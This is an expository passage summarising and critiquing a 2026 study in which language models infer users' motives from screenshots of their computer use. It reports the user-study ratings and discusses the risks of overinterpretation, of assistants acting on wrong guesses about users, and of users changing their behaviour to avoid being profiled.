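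Inferring motives saves the user all this effort. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes screenshots of someone's computer use for several days. A language model turns the screenshots into factual observations. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups each day's observations and proposes possible motives for them, then looks for patterns across days. For example, checking Instagram likes, competitive coding rankings and other people's salaries might together suggest that someone judges himself by comparison with others. Each observation can also support several conclusions.

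Nine people rated these conclusions and the output of an earlier system that mainly reported facts about them. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new system averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, while the earlier system averaged −0.37. For accuracy, the new system scored 1.30 and the earlier one 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but with only 174 ratings from nine people, this result doesn't show that the two systems were equally accurate.

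In a second test, 12 people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for their own tasks. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for meeting underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. Some participants were impressed, including one who thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion.

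That reaction is a reason for caution as well as praise, because people can find a statement revealing even if it would fit many other people. One participant accepted the conclusion that they pursued several commitments without a single clear focus, which must be true of many students. A better test would mix the conclusions about each participant with some about other participants and check whether people could pick out their own.

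Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to overinterpret behaviour. One participant called some of the conclusions "dramatized". Another didn't recognise herself in the system's description because it had collected her data during spring break. For a third, the system described a tension between cooking with friends and doing research, and treated it as a problem. He agreed that the tension existed but not that it was bad, though he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much.

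A wrong guess about a user's motive can do more damage than a wrong fact because it affects so many tasks. If the officer's assistant wrongly infers that she likes short summaries, the error affects only her summaries. She might always leave handwritten reports until Friday because the scans only arrive then. If the assistant instead infers that she avoids difficult work, it might start to break up her tasks, send reminders and simplify what it shows her.

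This approach may also put the most pressure on users to game the system. People already hide searches and avoid clicks to protect their music recommendations. If an assistant infers the officer's character from everything on the screen, the officer may hesitate to open a recipe at lunch.

Zhao and colleagues suggest involving users in forming the conclusions, which would bring back some of the effort the method was meant to save. The assistant could wait until it was about to act on a guess, and then ask, "You usually do the handwritten reports on Fridays. Is there a reason?"
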